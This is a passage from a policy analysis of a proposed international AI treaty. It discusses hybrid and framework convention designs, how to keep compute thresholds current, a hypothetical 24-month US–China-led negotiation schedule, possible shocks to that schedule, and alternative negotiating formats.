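Villalobos and Maas favour a hybrid AI convention, with a wide scope but also specific duties, and ways of carrying them out, on subjects where states already converge. They think a convention without these could be ineffective, as many earlier framework conventions have been. Incident warnings would probably qualify for specific duties in 2026, since Washington and Beijing have both endorsed the idea, but training limits clearly wouldn't. The hybrid would therefore be useful early on but would leave the hardest part of the problem to a later protocol that might never be agreed.

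*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes dealing with dangerous systems sooner. The paper, written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, calls for a convention on sharing AI's benefits, managing its risks and making decisions that the world accepts. The convention would have a first protocol on safety and security, which a core group could adopt before the protocol applied to everyone.

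The protocol would sort AI into four levels of risk. Low-risk systems would need no international rules. Developers of higher-risk systems would need a licence under common safety standards. Only a joint international laboratory could build or run very high-risk systems. Nobody could develop systems that posed an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safeguards existed. The protocol would also create a political council, a scientific commission, a monitoring agency and a way to settle disputes.

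Much of this depends on knowing a model's level before anyone has built it, and current tests can't reliably determine the level of even finished models. The joint laboratory would also be a huge concession for the United States, which would be sharing its most advanced work with its main rival. A core group could probably agree on licences much sooner than on the laboratory.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues make a better argument about timing when they discuss money. They think governments are more likely to accept and honour promises to redistribute the gains from AI if those promises are made before the gains arrive. This is a good reason to negotiate benefits alongside safety, especially after the experience with the pandemic annex. But separate protocols could let rich states join the one on safety and ignore the one on sharing benefits.

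### Changing the thresholds later

Whatever form a treaty takes, its numerical limits will need frequent changes. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a threshold must halve about every seven and a half months to stay equally strict. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP at the start of a 24-month negotiation would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP by the end.

Even a simplified procedure for updating a treaty can be too slow. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent that was not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists. The parties agreed to add this type of agent in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

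MIRI's draft gives the job to technical staff, subject to an American or Chinese veto. The related draft on the If Anyone Builds It website separates technical changes from political ones. Under its Article XIV, the technical secretariat can change definitions and methods with the support of a majority of the 15-member council. Changes to the purpose of an article or to voting procedures require a full amendment. A third of the parties must agree to consider an amendment, and any single party can then defeat it.

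The majority rule would be faster, but American senators would probably object that eight foreign governments could tighten limits on American companies. The United States made a similar complaint about the review clause in the Law of the Sea convention. A veto avoids this problem, but it lets a government whose developers benefit from an outdated threshold keep it by refusing every change.

One solution would be to write a falling threshold into the treaty. The threshold could drop by two thirds each year unless both powers agreed to a different figure, so neither could keep the old threshold by vetoing a change. Legislators would know the whole schedule before they approved it. But if algorithms improved more slowly than expected, the threshold would catch small developers whose models posed little danger. The treaty could therefore set a floor at which the automatic reductions stop.

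### A 24-month schedule

The schedule below is an example that no government has proposed. The United States and China start alone, but all UN members join the process before a full draft exists. In month 6 the General Assembly adopts a mandate, and a short opening session elects a chair. The sample mandate lasts 18 months, so it ends in month 24.

| Months | Stage | Who takes part | Product | Test for moving on |
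|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Core group | The United States and China | A list of duties to negotiate, terms for trial inspections, and a working incident channel | Both promise in writing to negotiate notice of training runs if the trials succeed |
| 4–9 | Trial inspections | Both governments, with observers from chip-supplying states | A score for each method and a draft verification annex | Every method that the draft treaty relies on has passed at both sites |
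| 8–11 | First text | The two powers and six states that supply chips or host large data centres | A full draft, with blanks where a method failed | Each power has named the articles it could not ratify, and they include none of the central duties |
| 11–15 | Wider consultation | About twenty states first, then all UN members | A revised draft, with a written reply to each region's requests | No region rejects the central duties, and some of the outsiders' changes are in the draft |
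| 16–22 | Conference | All UN members, with a chair's small group | A chair's text | Disputed articles become fewer at each session, and the last ones concern only numbers in the annexes |
| 23–24 | Adoption | All UN members | A treaty ready for signature | Consensus, or two thirds of the votes, including those of both powers |

The treaty would be the kind of hybrid that Villalobos and Maas recommend. It would contain full duties on incident warnings, notice of training runs and testing before release, and set a date to start negotiating a protocol on training limits. States could sign the treaty without waiting for the protocol. The sample mandate doesn't mention providing technology or training to other countries, so governments would need to add both to the mandate and settle the first transfers in the treaty's main text.

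A treaty adopted in month 24 would enter into force at the end of the third year if governments ratified it as fast as they did the Paris Agreement. Before then, the two powers could exchange incident warnings from month 4 and notices of training runs from month 12. Neither step needs a treaty, although companies would have to cooperate. The testing duty would take longer because, as Tanner and colleagues note, a June 2026 executive order gives the US government up to 30 days with new models before release only if developers volunteer. The order also expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Congress would therefore need to start on a law while the conference was still meeting.

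If the core group started in January 2027, the second UN Global Dialogue would take place in New York in month 5, alongside a high-level review of the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. Governments could use it to discuss the mandate a few weeks before the vote, with the scientific panel's next annual report in front of them. The timing of adoption causes another difficulty, because it would fall in November or December 2028, just after an American presidential election. The outgoing president could sign the treaty, but the next president would have to persuade the Senate to approve it or abandon the effort. Negotiators would be wise to brief both parties' candidates during the campaign.

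The schedule is optimistic and would probably overrun. It leaves time to repeat a failed trial inspection only once, and it allows seven months for a conference on a subject at least as contentious as plastics. The tests matter more than the dates, because a stage that fails its test early does governments much less harm than a conference that collapses in month 22.

### Three shocks

If the United States or China walked out during the trial inspections, the other states would lose little. They would keep whatever the engineers had learned, and the incident channel might survive because both governments benefit from it. A walkout in month 20 would be much worse because the mandate requires both powers to support adoption. The remaining states could continue with the articles on warnings and testing while the chair asked the absent government which articles it could not accept.

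The chair might also ask to extend the mandate. But during a six-month break, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete would grow by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8, and a government that wanted time to catch up would have gained it. It would be better to extend the mandate only once, and only if the absent government returned with specific amendments. No timetable can stop a government from walking out if it has decided it doesn't want a treaty.

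In the second case, a newspaper publishes the first text in month 9, two months before its planned release. The schedule still works fairly well, because all states have known since month 6 that a smaller group is drafting and when it will publish. Unlike the leak in Copenhagen, this one wouldn't reveal a secret negotiation. The drafters should publish the authentic version within a day or two, mark the articles that are still open, and start the wider consultation early.

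A leak could still do lasting damage if the file included notes on who had offered what, or on how to enter a data centre unnoticed. Drafters should keep offers and site details out of the treaty document. The talks would also be much less likely to survive a leak if the draft set limits for poorer countries but left the section on technology transfers blank, because this would confirm those countries' suspicion that they would be restricted without getting technology in return.

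The third shock comes in month 18, when a developer releases a model as capable as the current leaders but trained with a tenth of the compute. If the draft required notice of training runs above 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it might now miss equally capable models trained with only 3 × 10²⁴. Delegates could change the number in an afternoon, but changing the inspection rules would take longer. At the speed assumed for MIRI's chip limit, a cluster of 1,000 H100s would need 48 weeks for the larger run and less than five weeks for the smaller one. Inspectors would therefore have to watch many more sites, most of them smaller than the data centres in the trials.

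FLOP might also be the wrong thing to count. The United Nations panel attributes some recent progress to inference-time compute, the additional computing a finished model does while working on a problem. A rule that counts only training would miss this. The treaty could allow its technical annex to use other measures, such as test results or the size of the clusters that run a model. The two powers could also repeat the trial inspections at a smaller site during the conference.

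If the repeat trial failed, negotiators would have to choose between a threshold that was too high and a duty they couldn't verify. Adopting the high threshold with the automatic reductions would probably be the lesser mistake, because it would at least put the inspectors in place.

### A UN-wide negotiation or a permanent two-state deal

Governments could instead bring all UN members together from the first day, or leave the whole matter to the United States and China permanently.

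| Test | Staged schedule | All UN members from the start | Permanent two-state deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A text in two years at best, in force after about three | Probably more than three years to a text | Possibly months, for duties that need no new law |
| Legitimacy | Moderate: outsiders can change the draft but don't write the first one | Highest: every state can shape the text from the beginning | Low outside the two countries |
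| Transparency | Private drafting until month 11, then published drafts | Published drafts throughout, though the hard bargaining would move to smaller meetings | Whatever the two governments decide to publish |
| Verifiability | Trials come before the duties that depend on them | Poor, unless an expert group works first | Good at declared sites in the two countries, absent elsewhere |

The UN-wide negotiation would make most sense if the United States and China refused to talk to each other but were willing to join a larger conference. It could also work for incident warnings, which need little inspection. For anything stricter, 193 governments would be drafting obligations without knowing whether anyone could check compliance, and the two governments that could run the trials would have little reason to hurry.

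The two-state deal would be the best choice if a serious incident suddenly made both leaders willing to act, because waiting two years for a conference would waste the opportunity. But the deal would become less useful as other states caught up, and they would have no reason to accept inspectors under rules they had never seen.

The two governments could reduce this risk by giving their deal a three-year term and inviting other states to negotiate a replacement during that time. If the wider talks failed, either government might refuse to renew the deal, which would leave no limits. A permanent deal wouldn't be much more secure, because a government can usually withdraw by giving notice.
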